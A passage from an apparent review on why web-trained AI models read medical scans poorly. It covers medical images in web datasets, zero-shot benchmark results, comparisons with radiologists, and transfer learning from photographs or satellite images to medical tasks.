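| Ultrasound | 23% | below 15.5% |
| CT | 17% | 46.4% |
| MRI | 10% | 23.1% |

One column counts tests and the other counts single images, and the case-report dataset includes only images that its makers could pair with a similar one. Still, the reversal between X-ray and CT is large. X-rays are cheap and common, and a routine one rarely merits an article.

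### Counting medical images in web corpora

LAION-5B is one of the few very large web collections that outsiders can examine. LAION, a non-profit organisation, built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), LAION started with more than 50 billion images from the archive and kept 5.8 billion. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION looked for images with alt text, the short description that a page's author can attach to a picture. It discarded tiny or broken files, then used CLIP to score how well each image matched its text and dropped roughly the worst-matching 90%.

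This procedure misses hospital data because it collects pictures displayed on web pages and skips downloadable archives of DICOM files. The CLIP filter may also discard a disproportionate share of the medical images that are collected. CLIP does no better than guessing on some tissue images, so it may give a correct specialist caption a low score.

Two teams have searched LAION-5B for tissue images by CLIP similarity. *Quilt-1M* took 1,000 sample pairs from journals and YouTube and retrieved the 3,000 most similar LAION entries for each. Of up to 3 million results, 22,682 remained after duplicates and non-English text were removed. *A New Era in Computational Pathology* (2024), which describes the OpenPath dataset, used a classifier to exclude other kinds of image and found 32,041.

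Both numbers count the images a particular search found, and the true total is probably higher. The larger one is about 5 images per million. Even if that search missed nine out of ten tissue images, they would make up only about 0.005% of the collection. Neither search covered X-rays, CT or MRI, which may be more or less common than tissue images.

A better measurement exists for another specialist field, satellite and aerial imagery. In *SkyScript*, Wang, Prabha and colleagues (2023) estimated how much of it is in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. They labeled 2,000 satellite or aerial images and 50,000 others, and trained a simple classifier on the images' CLIP features. The classifier was 99.96% accurate on the tenth of the images held out for testing. It identified 726,000 of LAION-2B's 2.3 billion images, or 0.03%, as satellite or aerial.

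That accuracy corresponds to two mistakes in 5,200 test images, which still leaves the count uncertain because satellite images are so rare. If both mistakes were other images misclassified as satellite images, the same error rate across 2.3 billion images would produce about 920,000 false detections, more than the whole count. If both were satellite images that the classifier missed, the count would be about right. The 0.03% is therefore a rough estimate that is more likely to be too high than too low, and a lower figure would mean the field is even more underrepresented.

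The reasons resemble those in medicine, except for privacy. According to Wang and colleagues, companies and government agencies own the images and often charge for access, and the images usually lack descriptive text. To work around this, the team matched freely licensed images to labels from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain, and obtained 2.6 million pairs. Hospitals have radiologists' reports describing their scans, but the reports are as private as the scans. This scarcity matters because models tend to recognize a concept better the more often it appears in their pretraining data.

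Leading commercial models may have been trained on more medical data than LAION contains, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish their training data. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data either. Zhao and colleagues write that general-purpose proprietary models lack access to private clinical imaging. This is probably true of most hospital archives, given the legal obstacles, but a company could have licensed some scans without announcing it.

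## How well do web-trained models read medical images without further training?

The scarcity of scans on the web would not matter if a model trained on web data could already read scans well. The hospital could use such a model zero-shot, which Tramèr and colleagues count as perfect privacy, without training on its 12,000 chest X-rays. A poor zero-shot score is weaker evidence that the mismatch matters, because fine-tuning on a modest number of scans might still make the model accurate.

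### An early test on lymph-node tissue

The best-known failure comes from BASIC-L, a model that Google researchers built as a much larger relative of CLIP. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, trained it on 6.6 billion captioned images, 16 times as many as CLIP had. One part of the model turns an image into a vector of length 1, and another part does the same for a caption. Training takes a batch of 65,536 image-caption pairs and, for each image i, reduces the loss

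−log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ],

where s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar scores. The loss is small when an image lies closer to its own caption than to the other 65,535.

Used zero-shot, BASIC-L classified 85.7% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, against 76.2% for CLIP. It did much worse on PatchCamelyon, where the model must decide whether small images cut from microscope scans of lymph nodes show cancer. On the 32,768 test images, BASIC-L scored 59.6% and CLIP scored 63.0%, while guessing would give about 50%. BASIC-L did no better than CLIP on this task despite training on 16 times as much web data. Tramèr and colleagues, who cite the BASIC-L result, mistakenly call PatchCamelyon a skin lesion dataset.

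Pham and colleagues blame their training data, which they collected from the web "without any emphasis on medical images". The loss function suggests how this could happen. The larger search for tissue images in LAION-5B found about 5 per million. If BASIC-L's data had the same share, batches would average a third of a tissue image each, and only about 4% would contain two or more. The model could then nearly always match a tissue image to its caption by recognizing only that it was a microscope slide, and would seldom have to tell a cancerous slide from a healthy one. The true share of tissue images is unknown and probably higher, but it would have to be far higher for the model to need that distinction often.

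A low zero-shot score may have causes other than missing training images. BASIC-L also scored just 40.3% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that simple models classify almost perfectly, although Pham and colleagues found plenty of digits in part of its training data. They suspect that the part of the model that handles text is the cause. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, they raised accuracy from 51.0% to 55.7% by rewording the sentences that describe the classes. Wording could therefore also explain some of the failure on PatchCamelyon, though they did not test this.

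### What ten times as many images buys

If a shortage of images explains such failures, accuracy on a concept should rise with the number of times it appears in pretraining. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured this relationship in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* for 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. Some concepts were class names such as "goldfish", and others were nouns from captions.

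To count how often a concept appears in a pretraining collection, the researchers first searched the captions. They reduced every noun to its dictionary form and indexed the captions by noun. For a concept of several words, they kept the captions that contained all of them. They then used an image-tagging program, RAM++, to find the pictures that showed the concept, and counted only the pairs that passed both searches. Checking both matters because captions are often wrong. In 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M, and 36% of those in a collection from Flickr, the picture and the caption had no concept in common.

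The team compared these counts with the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models pretrained on four collections of 3 million to 400 million pairs. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(count).

Here b is the number of percentage points gained from a tenfold increase in training images. For illustration, if b is 10 and a model recognizes a concept 30% of the time after training on 100 images of it, it would reach 40% after 1,000 images, 50% after 10,000 and 60% after 100,000. Going from 30% to 40% would take 900 more images, while going from 50% to 60% would take 90,000 more. Doubling the number of images would add about 3 points, whatever the starting accuracy.

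Common concepts might have more near-copies of the test pictures in the pretraining data. The team checked this with a model pretrained on a set of 200 million images after removing the 50 million most similar to the test sets. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight-line relation remained. It also held for models pretrained on 30 million artificial images with artificial captions.

More than two-thirds of the concepts occurred at almost negligible frequencies, and the same ones tended to be rare in all the collections. A test called "Let It Wag!" covers 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

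For medicine, the relation implies that web data will run out long before accuracy is high. Ten times the 32,041 tissue images found in the LAION-5B search would be about 320,000, more than the 232,039 pairs left in Quilt-1M after cleaning. The shortage is worse for rare findings. Wang, Zhang and Mehta (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmedical 2026*, analyzed an enlarged version of ROCOv2, the radiology collection from medical journals. Its 97,364 training images are labeled with 2,646 medical concepts, but the 32 most common account for half of all the labels, and the 1,000th most common appears 36 times. Collecting 360 examples of that concept with the same mix of cases would take nearly a million images, about five times as many as Rückert and colleagues found in the whole 2022 journal archive before removing duplicates and unusable captions.

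These are extrapolations, because none of the 17 classification datasets in the study was medical, and a relation found across everyday concepts may have a different slope for tumours. A model may also learn something about a rare disease from a common one that resembles it. Larger models did better on rare concepts than their ImageNet scores would predict, and today's leading models are far larger than the CLIP models in the study, so they need separate tests.

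### Exam questions are not scans

Leading models score very well on medical exams, but those scores are weak evidence of whether they can read images. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) reports that the best of several GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 setups correctly answered 94.8% of 839 multiple-choice questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The models were released before the exams, so the questions cannot have been in their training data.

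Questions that came with an image were harder. The odds of a correct answer were 0.33 times those for text-only questions when the model received the image and 0.11 times when it did not. For a model that answers 95% of text-only questions correctly, those ratios correspond to about 86% with the image and 68% without it. The image helped, but a model could answer most of these questions without it.

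Radiology exams have the same weakness. According to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*, OpenAI's o3 model answered 67% of the questions correctly from the text alone and 72% with the images. Models can infer much of the diagnosis from the written history and the list of five possible answers, but hospital scans don't come with such a list.

In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) asked models which findings a chest X-ray showed, in one test from the radiologist's written report and in another from the image itself. The best AUROC was 100 from the reports and 77 from the images. The two tests used X-rays from different collections, which may explain part of the 23-point gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

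### Scores on scans, tissue and skin

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest recent test in October 2026, using 86 tasks and 179,111 cases from public datasets. They did not train any model on the tasks. They chose "System 1" models, which return a probability for each of several fixed options instead of writing an answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.14 are proprietary. Cloudflare's Clef and Clef-flash have open weights, so a hospital can run them on its own computers.

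Averaged over tasks, the best model's AUROC was 94 on medical knowledge, nearly all of it exam questions, and 89 on basic properties of an image, such as the body part or the scanning method. It was 84 on findings in a single flat image and 69 on findings in three-dimensional CT and MRI scans. The average hides wide differences between tasks:

| Task | Test cases | AUROC, lowest to highest of the four models |
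|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 794 | 99–100 |
| Pneumonia in children's chest X-rays | 624 | 93–96 |
| Fourteen findings in chest X-rays | 716 | 72–77 |
| Type of tissue in bowel samples | 900 | 87–98 |
| Type of skin lesion | 515 | 83–90 |
| Melanoma or another skin lesion | 33,126 | 56–78 |
| Level of suspicion in mammograms | 704 | 61–69 |
| Bleeding in head CT scans | 81 | 83–90 |
| Prostate cancer in MRI scans | 200 | 44–59 |
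| Blood clots in CT scans of the lungs | 150 | 51–54 |

These models recognize what kind of image they have, but often cannot tell whether the patient is ill. One would expect this if they had seen many medical images but had seldom needed to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, showed the same pattern. It named the scanning method correctly for all 515 images but detected between 0% and 90% of abnormalities, depending on the finding.

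Web-trained models have improved a lot on tissue images since BASIC-L. An AUROC of 98 on bowel samples is nearly perfect, although telling muscle from fat is easier than spotting cancer cells in a lymph node, and AUROC is not comparable with BASIC-L's accuracy. On skin images, the models sorted lesions into types fairly well, but on the much larger melanoma test the best of them ranked a melanoma above another lesion only 78% of the time.

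The best model reached an AUROC of 59 on prostate MRI scans, while radiologists reading scans from the same source reached 86. On imaging tasks with a comparable published result, the best model equalled or beat that result in 8 of 35 cases, and the median shortfall was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the published results came from models trained for the task. On text tasks, the best model equalled or beat the published result in 13 of 26 cases, and the median shortfall was 0.01.

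The test format, which is unrelated to the pretraining data, probably accounts for some of the failure on CT and MRI. The models accept at most four images at a time and no 3D volumes, so the team sent each scan as separate slices 3 to 10 millimetres apart, and a small clot can lie between two slices. For yes-or-no questions, the team used the highest probability from any slice. The team also shrank mammograms to 1,024 pixels on the long side, which leaves only a few pixels for the calcium deposits that can signal cancer.

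Across 32 text and 2D image tasks, models that write out their reasoning beat models from the same family that answer directly by 3 to 5 percentage points of balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class. For the one pair whose imaging results Yang and colleagues highlight, the gap on images was only 0.4 points. They did not test the largest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which they expect to be more accurate on many tasks.

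Open models show a similar divide between text and images. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi (2026) tested five open models, including Google's general Gemma 4 and its medically tuned MedGemma 1.5, on 4,435 questions from seven radiology tasks. A model with 3 billion weights came close to models with 27 billion on the text of radiology reports, but not on the images. Erickson and Salehi also warn that a hospital would have to calibrate the models' probabilities locally before relying on them. That takes labeled cases from its own patients, so even zero-shot use may require some private data.

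In another contest, Wang and colleagues used models to caption radiology images from journals. MedGemma, with 4 billion weights, scored 0.319 overall zero-shot, while the general-purpose Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, scored 0.357 after fine-tuning on the task. Size does not explain the difference, because BLIP, which is roughly a hundredth the size of that Gemma 3 model, scored 0.356 after fine-tuning. Some of the gain may come from learning how journal authors phrase captions, which has no clinical value.

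### Comparisons with radiologists

Direct comparisons with radiologists are rarer. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a company that makes a radiology model, notes that most radiology models handle only one type of scan, usually chest X-rays, and that developers rarely test them on the exams that certify radiologists.

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India has tested leading general models on cases chosen to be difficult. Its first benchmark, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), has 50 cases, made up of 24 CT, 13 MRI and 13 X-ray. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, GPT-5 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%. Two months later, Singh (2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Its lead over the trainees is only about three cases and could be chance, but the 22-point gain over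 Gemini 2.5 Pro is too large to dismiss that way.

The lab's revised test has 200 cases and asks for a confidence rating from 0 to 4 with each answer. A model may also reply that it does not know. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists earned 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points. The best of the 16 models tested, one of which was Anthropic's Claude Fable, earned 758, or 77% of the radiologists' score. The two tests use different scoring, so the much narrower gap, compared with 30% against 83% on the earlier test, can't be read as a measure of progress. Because the lab chose hard cases, neither test shows how the models would do on a normal day's scans, which are mostly easier.

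In a smaller study, *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven leading systems 32 real patient cases with the patients' own images, and experts graded all 224 answers against what had happened to the patients. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. Radiologists make this mistake too, and they train themselves to keep looking. Training on journal figures, which seldom require a search, could encourage the habit, but the study did not test this explanation. The researchers chose every case for a feature that misleads pattern-matching, so the failures don't show how often the problem arises in routine work.

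Zhao and colleagues trained Neuro-VL on nearly one million imaging studies from Michigan Medicine and compared it on brain scans with leading general models and specialized medical ones. Neuro-VL was better at diagnosing, locating and describing abnormalities and at writing full reports. It was also less likely than the leading OpenAI and Google models to be misled by clinical assumptions. Some of the test scans came from the same health system as the training data, which favours Neuro-VL, but it also did better on datasets from other countries. The results suggest that hospital archives contain a lot that general models have not learned, though Neuro-VL's developers ran the comparison themselves.

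### Undisclosed training data and leaked tests

A high score from a commercial model does not show that web data is enough to read medical images, because the model's undisclosed training data may include licensed scans or answers that paid doctors wrote. MedGemma was tuned on medical data before anyone tested it zero-shot. For these models, "zero-shot" means only that the tester did not train the model on the task.

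Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. GPT-6 Luna Decisions failed to find blood clots in the lungs from separate CT slices, even with whatever undisclosed medical data it was trained on. A model pretrained only on web data would presumably do no better on the same test.

Test images may also have been in the training data. Yang and colleagues used only public datasets, some of which have been online for years, and they acknowledge that this can raise scores, especially on text tasks. The pneumonia scores of 93 to 96 do not prove that further training is unnecessary, even though the task is the hospital's own. The images come from a widely copied public collection and show children, whereas most hospitals also treat adults. On the broader set of 14 chest findings, no model scored above 77. Private test cases avoid overlap with training data, and the ClinEdge team has held back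 28 of its 32 for that reason, though this makes its results harder for others to check.

The remaining errors may not all come from a shortage of medical images, because general models still struggle with images in general. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of 161 questions about scientific images, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 59%, even though the models could zoom in and run code. The web has billions of ordinary photographs, yet models can still miscount the objects in them. A model may miss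 a second nodule on a chest X-ray for the same reason, and more X-rays in its pretraining data might not fix that.

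## Do features learned from ordinary photographs help with medical scans?

A model that reads scans poorly zero-shot may still help a hospital that fine-tunes it on its own 12,000 X-rays. To test this, researchers have compared networks pretrained on photographs with the same architectures trained from scratch or pretrained on medical images. The researchers cited below trained without differential privacy, so they could update every weight for as many steps as they liked.

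### Early doubts about ImageNet weights

By 2019, developers of medical models routinely started from ImageNet weights. In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether this improved accuracy on about 250,000 retinal photographs, used to detect diabetic eye disease, and on CheXpert, a large dataset of chest X-rays. They trained each network from random weights and from ImageNet weights, and repeated each run three times.

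Starting from ImageNet weights instead of training from scratch made very little difference. On retinal photographs, ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 24 million weights, reached an AUROC of 96.4 from scratch and 96.7 from ImageNet weights. Small networks designed for comparison gained almost nothing, and the smallest, with about 1 million weights, scored 95.8 either way. On chest X-rays, ImageNet weights changed ResNet-50's scores on five findings by about a point at most, raising some and lowering others.

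ImageNet weights helped more when ResNet-50 had fewer retinal photographs to learn from:

| Retinal photographs | Random weights | ImageNet weights | Random weights at ImageNet scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2 | 94.6 | not tested |
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 95.8 |

The last column comes from an experiment that separates the effect of learned features from the effect of weight size. For each layer, Raghu and colleagues computed the mean and variance of the ImageNet weights, then drew new random weights from a normal distribution with those values. The new weights have a sensible size for each layer but contain none of the features learned from photographs.

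With 10,000 images, close to the hospital's 12,000, using the ImageNet weights raised the score by 1.5 points, and using only their scale raised it by 1.1. ResNet-50 was also too large for so little data. When trained from scratch on 5,000 images, two of the small networks scored 93.6 and ResNet-50 scored 92.2, so pretraining helped partly by compensating for ResNet-50's excess size.

### The weight-transfusion experiment

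Raghu and colleagues transplanted layers a few at a time to find out which ones held useful features. ResNet-50 consists of a first layer, called conv1, and four blocks of several layers each.

1. Copy the ImageNet weights into conv1 and fill the rest of the network with random weights.
2. Train the whole network on the retinal photographs and count the steps until its AUROC reaches 91.
3. Repeat with conv1 and the first block copied, then with conv1 and two blocks, and so on up to the whole network.

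Copying only conv1, the network's first layer, gave the largest single saving in training steps, although each block contains many more layers. Most of the remaining benefit came from the lowest part of the network. The first layer of an image network typically responds to edges and stripes, and filling conv1 with Gabor filters, striped patterns that a formula generates without any photographs, had the same effect as copying it. The network also learned as fast and scored as well as with full transfer when its upper blocks were half as wide and started from random weights.

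With 5,000 images, copying conv1 alone raised the AUROC from 92.2 to 92.9, while copying every layer raised it to 94.6. The upper layers, or at least the scale of their weights, therefore accounted for most of the accuracy gain when labeled images were scarce.

### Small datasets and transformers

Raghu and colleagues used two datasets that were very large by medical standards, and all their networks were convolutional. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, which builds in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other, so it assumes less and has more to learn from data.

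*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) tested both kinds on five datasets from three starting points: random weights, random weights scaled to match the ImageNet weights, and the ImageNet weights themselves. It also measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of the features that a standard network computes for two sets of images. A larger distance means the images are less similar. Each table cell gives the scores from the three starting points in that order.

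| Dataset | Images | Distance | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S, a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 3,662 | 160 | 84.5 / 84.8 / 88.8 | 68.4 / 72.1 / 89.4 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 155 | 91.9 / 93.3 / 95.7 | 90.7 / 89.5 / 94.9 |
| Skin lesions | 25,333 | 141 | 66.4 / 63.5 / 79.5 | 57.6 / 60.7 / 82.4 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 224,316 | 181 | 79.6 / 79.4 / 80.0 | 74.0 / 73.4 / 79.2 |
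| Lymph-node tissue (PatchCamelyon) | 327,680 | 202 | 94.8 / 95.9 / 96.0 | 92.1 / 91.6 / 96.2 |

The rows use different measures (agreement with graders for the retina, recall for skin and AUROC for the others), so scores can be compared only within a row. On the two largest datasets, ImageNet weights added about a point or less to ResNet-50, and on the tissue images the scale of the weights alone accounted for nearly all of the gain. This agrees with what Raghu and colleagues found. On the three smaller datasets, ImageNet weights added 4 to 13 points to ResNet-50 and 4 to 25 points to the transformer, and scale explained little of the gain.

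Pretraining improved the transformer by about 5 points even on CheXpert, but this only brought it level with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. On skin lesions, the pretrained transformer beat ResNet-50.

Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that feature reuse matters more when the dataset is smaller and when it is closer to ImageNet. Their five datasets cannot fully separate the effects of size and closeness, because the two largest are also the two most distant from ImageNet. Of the other three, the skin photograph dataset is the largest and still gained the most, which favours closeness as the explanation, but its results use a different performance measure.

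The tissue row shows that ResNet-50, trained from scratch on hundreds of thousands of labeled images, reaches an AUROC of 95 on PatchCamelyon, where zero-shot BASIC-L did little better than guessing. The zero-shot model failed because it lacked knowledge that labels can supply, if a hospital has enough of them.

Pretraining on more photographs also helped, although 14 million did about as well as 300 million. In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) pretrained networks of up to 380 million weights on ImageNet, on a 14-million-image version of it, and on 300 million images from Google's JFT collection, then fine-tuned them on three medical tasks. The largest network, pretrained on the most photographs, beat an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 by 1.2 points of AUROC on mammograms, 1.2 on chest X-rays, and 5.3 points of accuracy on photographs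 of skin conditions, the task most like web photography. The larger models also needed only 30% to 60% of the medical training data to match the ResNet-50.

### A model trained on 1.7 billion web images

Meta trained DINOv3 on 1.7 billion web images without human labels, and its largest version has 7 billion weights. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze three smaller versions and trained only small additional layers on medical data. They used a linear probe for X-rays and CT, and somewhat larger heads for tissue slides and for outlining organs and tumours.

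The reported metric for outlining tasks is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's and the expert's outlines, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 100. For neurons, the reported metric is the variation of information, an error measure that increases when cells are wrongly split or merged, so lower is better.

| Task | Measure | Best DINOv3 version | Comparison model |
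|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen findings in chest X-rays | AUROC | 78.7 | 77.7 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | AUROC | 87.1 | 88.3 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Eighteen findings in chest CT | AUROC | 79.8 | 73.1 (CT-CLIP) |
| Cancer in lymph-node slides | AUROC | 84.0 | 96.5 (UNI) |
| Ten organ and tumour outlines, average | Dice | 74 | 81 (nnU-Net) |
| Tumours in whole-body PET/CT | Dice | 14.5 | 62.5 (VSmTrans) |
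| Neurons in electron microscopy | Error | 1.78 | 0.57 (CAD) |

On X-rays and CT, a model trained on web images performed comparably to medical models. However, those medical models were not strong baselines. BiomedCLIP was trained on captioned figures from journal articles, which are a limited source of medical images, and CT-CLIP was trained on only about 50,000 scans.

On tissue slides, DINOv3, which was pretrained on web images, did much worse than UNI and CONCH, which were pretrained on tissue images. UNI and CONCH had AUROCs of 96.5 and 96.1, while DINOv3 scored no higher than a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, at 84.2. DINOv3 had trained on more than a thousand times as many images as the ResNet-50. The gap also appeared on slides from hospitals that had supplied no training slides, where UNI and CONCH classified about 94% correctly and the DINOv3 versions 71% to 76%.

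DINOv3 handles stained tissue much worse than X-rays, and colour does not explain the gap. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (Zhao, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2024) found that ImageNet transfer did better on colour medical images than on grey ones, which would favour stained tissue. Liu and colleagues suggest that the features capture shapes and structures because web photographs usually show an object. Such features would help more with an enlarged heart, which changes the heart's outline, than with stained tissue, where a pathologist judges the fine texture of cells. PET scans are even less like photographs, because they show where a radioactive tracer collects in active tissue rather than what the anatomy looks like. Liu and colleagues did not test their explanation directly.

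The PET and microscopy comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the pretraining data, because the rival models had all their weights trained on the task while DINOv3 stayed frozen. DINOv3's small head may also explain part of the gap. On a second PET dataset, covering head and neck tumours, the best DINOv3 version was well behind but did not fail completely, scoring 40 against 56 for the best rival.

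Larger versions of DINOv3 were not reliably better. On the fourteen X-ray findings, the small, medium and large versions scored 77.9, 78.3 and 78.7. The medium version scored highest on chest CT, and on lymph-node slides the small version scored 84.0 to the medium version's 80.5. Raising the image resolution improved scores on the X-ray findings only up to 512 × 512 pixels, after which they fell. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a larger model pretrained on web images will perform better on its scans.

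### How close must medical pretraining data be?

Pretraining on medical images is the obvious alternative to pretraining on photographs, but medical images vary widely. In *From pre-training to downstream performance*, Krones (2026) varied only the pretraining images. Each time, Krones pretrained a small vision transformer, without labels, on 100,000 images of one kind, fine-tuned it on 75,312 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested it on X-rays from the same source and from other hospitals. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five findings.

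| Starting point | NIH | Vietnam | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 67.7 | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 80.5 | 80.7 | 72.5 |
| ImageNet, then retinal scans | 80.2 | 77.3 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet, then chest CT | 79.7 | 77.0 | 71.9 |
| Chest X-rays only | 81.8 | 90.5 | 74.1 |
| ImageNet, then chest X-rays | 82.0 | 91.4 | 74.9 |

Only additional pretraining on chest X-rays beat ImageNet alone. Chest CT shows the same organs and many of the same diseases as chest X-rays, but as slices instead of a projection. Adding CT pretraining gave slightly worse results than ImageNet alone. Krones suggests that the extra pretraining made the network forget some of what it had learned from photographs.

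Pretraining on X-rays rather than ImageNet raised the score by about 1.5 points at the source hospital and about 10 points in Vietnam. Matched pretraining may therefore matter most to clinics that use a detector trained elsewhere. The 10-point gap is somewhat uncertain, because the ImageNet model's score in Vietnam varied by more than 3 points from run to run.

Krones also pretrained a network on retinal scans alone. It scored 80.3 at NIH, compared with 67.7 when training started from random weights, though the pretraining data included no lung images. For a transformer, much of the benefit of pretraining seems not to depend on what the images show, which fits what Raghu and colleagues found when they kept the scale of the pretrained weights but discarded the features.

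The strongest results for in-domain pretraining come from models trained on far more than 100,000 images. Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues built RAD-DINO at Microsoft by continuing the self-supervised training of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, on 838,000 medical images (*Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, 2024). They then froze the model and trained linear probes on chest X-ray datasets from hospitals outside the pretraining data.

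They mostly report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which suits rare findings. A perfect classifier scores 100, and random guessing scores roughly the percentage of patients who have the finding.

| Model | Pretraining data | Seven findings, AUPRC | Collapsed lung, AUPRC | Pneumonia, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | web images with captions | 23.4 | 43.6 | 84.2 |
| BiomedCLIP | journal figures with captions | 35.9 | 60.4 | 87.5 |
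| MRM | chest X-rays with reports | 51.3 | 74.9 | 89.0 |
| RAD-DINO | photographs, then chest X-rays | 52.8 | 80.1 | 88.4 |

Frozen in-domain features scored more than twice as high as CLIP's on the seven findings. BiomedCLIP scored in between. Only 222,000 of its 15 million image-caption pairs contained X-rays. RAD-DINO's largest lead was in detecting chest tubes, where it scored 90.8 and CLIP scored 29.6. RAD-DINO used larger images than some of the other models, which helps with thin tubes, but a version limited to 224 × 224 pixels still outperformed the models trained to match images to text.

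CLIP trails the best medical models by only about 5 points on pneumonia, the hospital's own task. Pérez-García and colleagues think this is because public datasets contain plenty of X-rays with pneumonia. Liu and colleagues measured a score of 87.1 for the newer DINOv3 on the same collection. The two teams divided the data differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a pneumonia detector would lose little accuracy by starting from features learned from photographs, while a detector for tuberculosis or scarred lungs might lose a lot.

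RAD-DINO learned from medical images in addition to photographs, and its developers found that starting from DINOv2's weights helped. In Krones's test, the best network at all three sites in the table had also been trained on photographs before X-rays. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* repeats the comparison between photographs and chest X-rays under differential privacy.

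### Satellite images for eye scans

Non-medical public images can resemble medical ones. In satellite images, rivers and roads branch like blood vessels, and such images raise few privacy problems. *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (Budimir, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of DINOv3 with the same architecture and about 300 million weights each. One was trained on 1.7 billion photographs and the other on 493 million satellite images. The team froze both models and trained small prediction heads on top of them, using several kinds of eye images.

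The satellite version was usually better on images that look straight at the retina:

| Task | Photographs | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in wide-angle retinal images, Dice | 37.3 | 42.5 |
| Vessels in wide-angle retinal images, Dice | 46.4 | 47.9 |
| Capillaries in high-magnification images, Dice | 56.1 | 60.2 |
| Signs of diabetic eye disease and optic disc, Dice | 45.7 | 48.0 |
| Vessels in standard retinal photographs, Dice | 60.6 | 60.5 |
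| Diabetic swelling in cross-sectional scans, accuracy | 86.2 | 83.9 |

On the fourth task, the satellite version also beat two models specialized for eye images. MAE-RETFound, trained on about 900,000 retinal photographs, scored 43.2. DINOv3-RETFound, which started from the photograph version of DINOv3 and was trained further on retinal photographs, scored 42.4. The extra training apparently made the features worse for outlining small structures. Budimir and colleagues point out that this training skipped the final stages of DINOv3's original training, which sharpen fine detail. The pretraining method can therefore cancel the benefit of choosing more suitable images.

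Cross-sectional scans of the retina look less like a river delta, and the results on them are mixed or reversed. The model pretrained on satellite images outlined the retina's layers better but did worse on three of five kinds of lesion, and it ranked last at grading diabetic swelling. A model pretrained on cross-sectional eye scans ranked first at grading, with 88.9% accuracy.

This evidence is promising but covers only one organ. The gains are a few Dice points, the scores are low in absolute terms because the heads were simple, and one of the wide-angle datasets has only 15 images. The models were not fine-tuned, and fine-tuning might have narrowed the differences.

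### What happens when every weight can change

Fine-tuning often narrows the gap between networks pretrained on medical images and those pretrained on ordinary photographs. *Self-Supervised Learning for Knee Osteoarthritis* (2026) compared the two on grading the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays, with a tenth of the labels available. With a linear probe, the best network pretrained on unlabeled X-rays reached an accuracy of 0.422, against 0.320 for the network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. After full fine-tuning, the ImageNet network was slightly ahead, at 0.646 against 0.636. Fine-tuning improved both networks by far more than the original gap between them.

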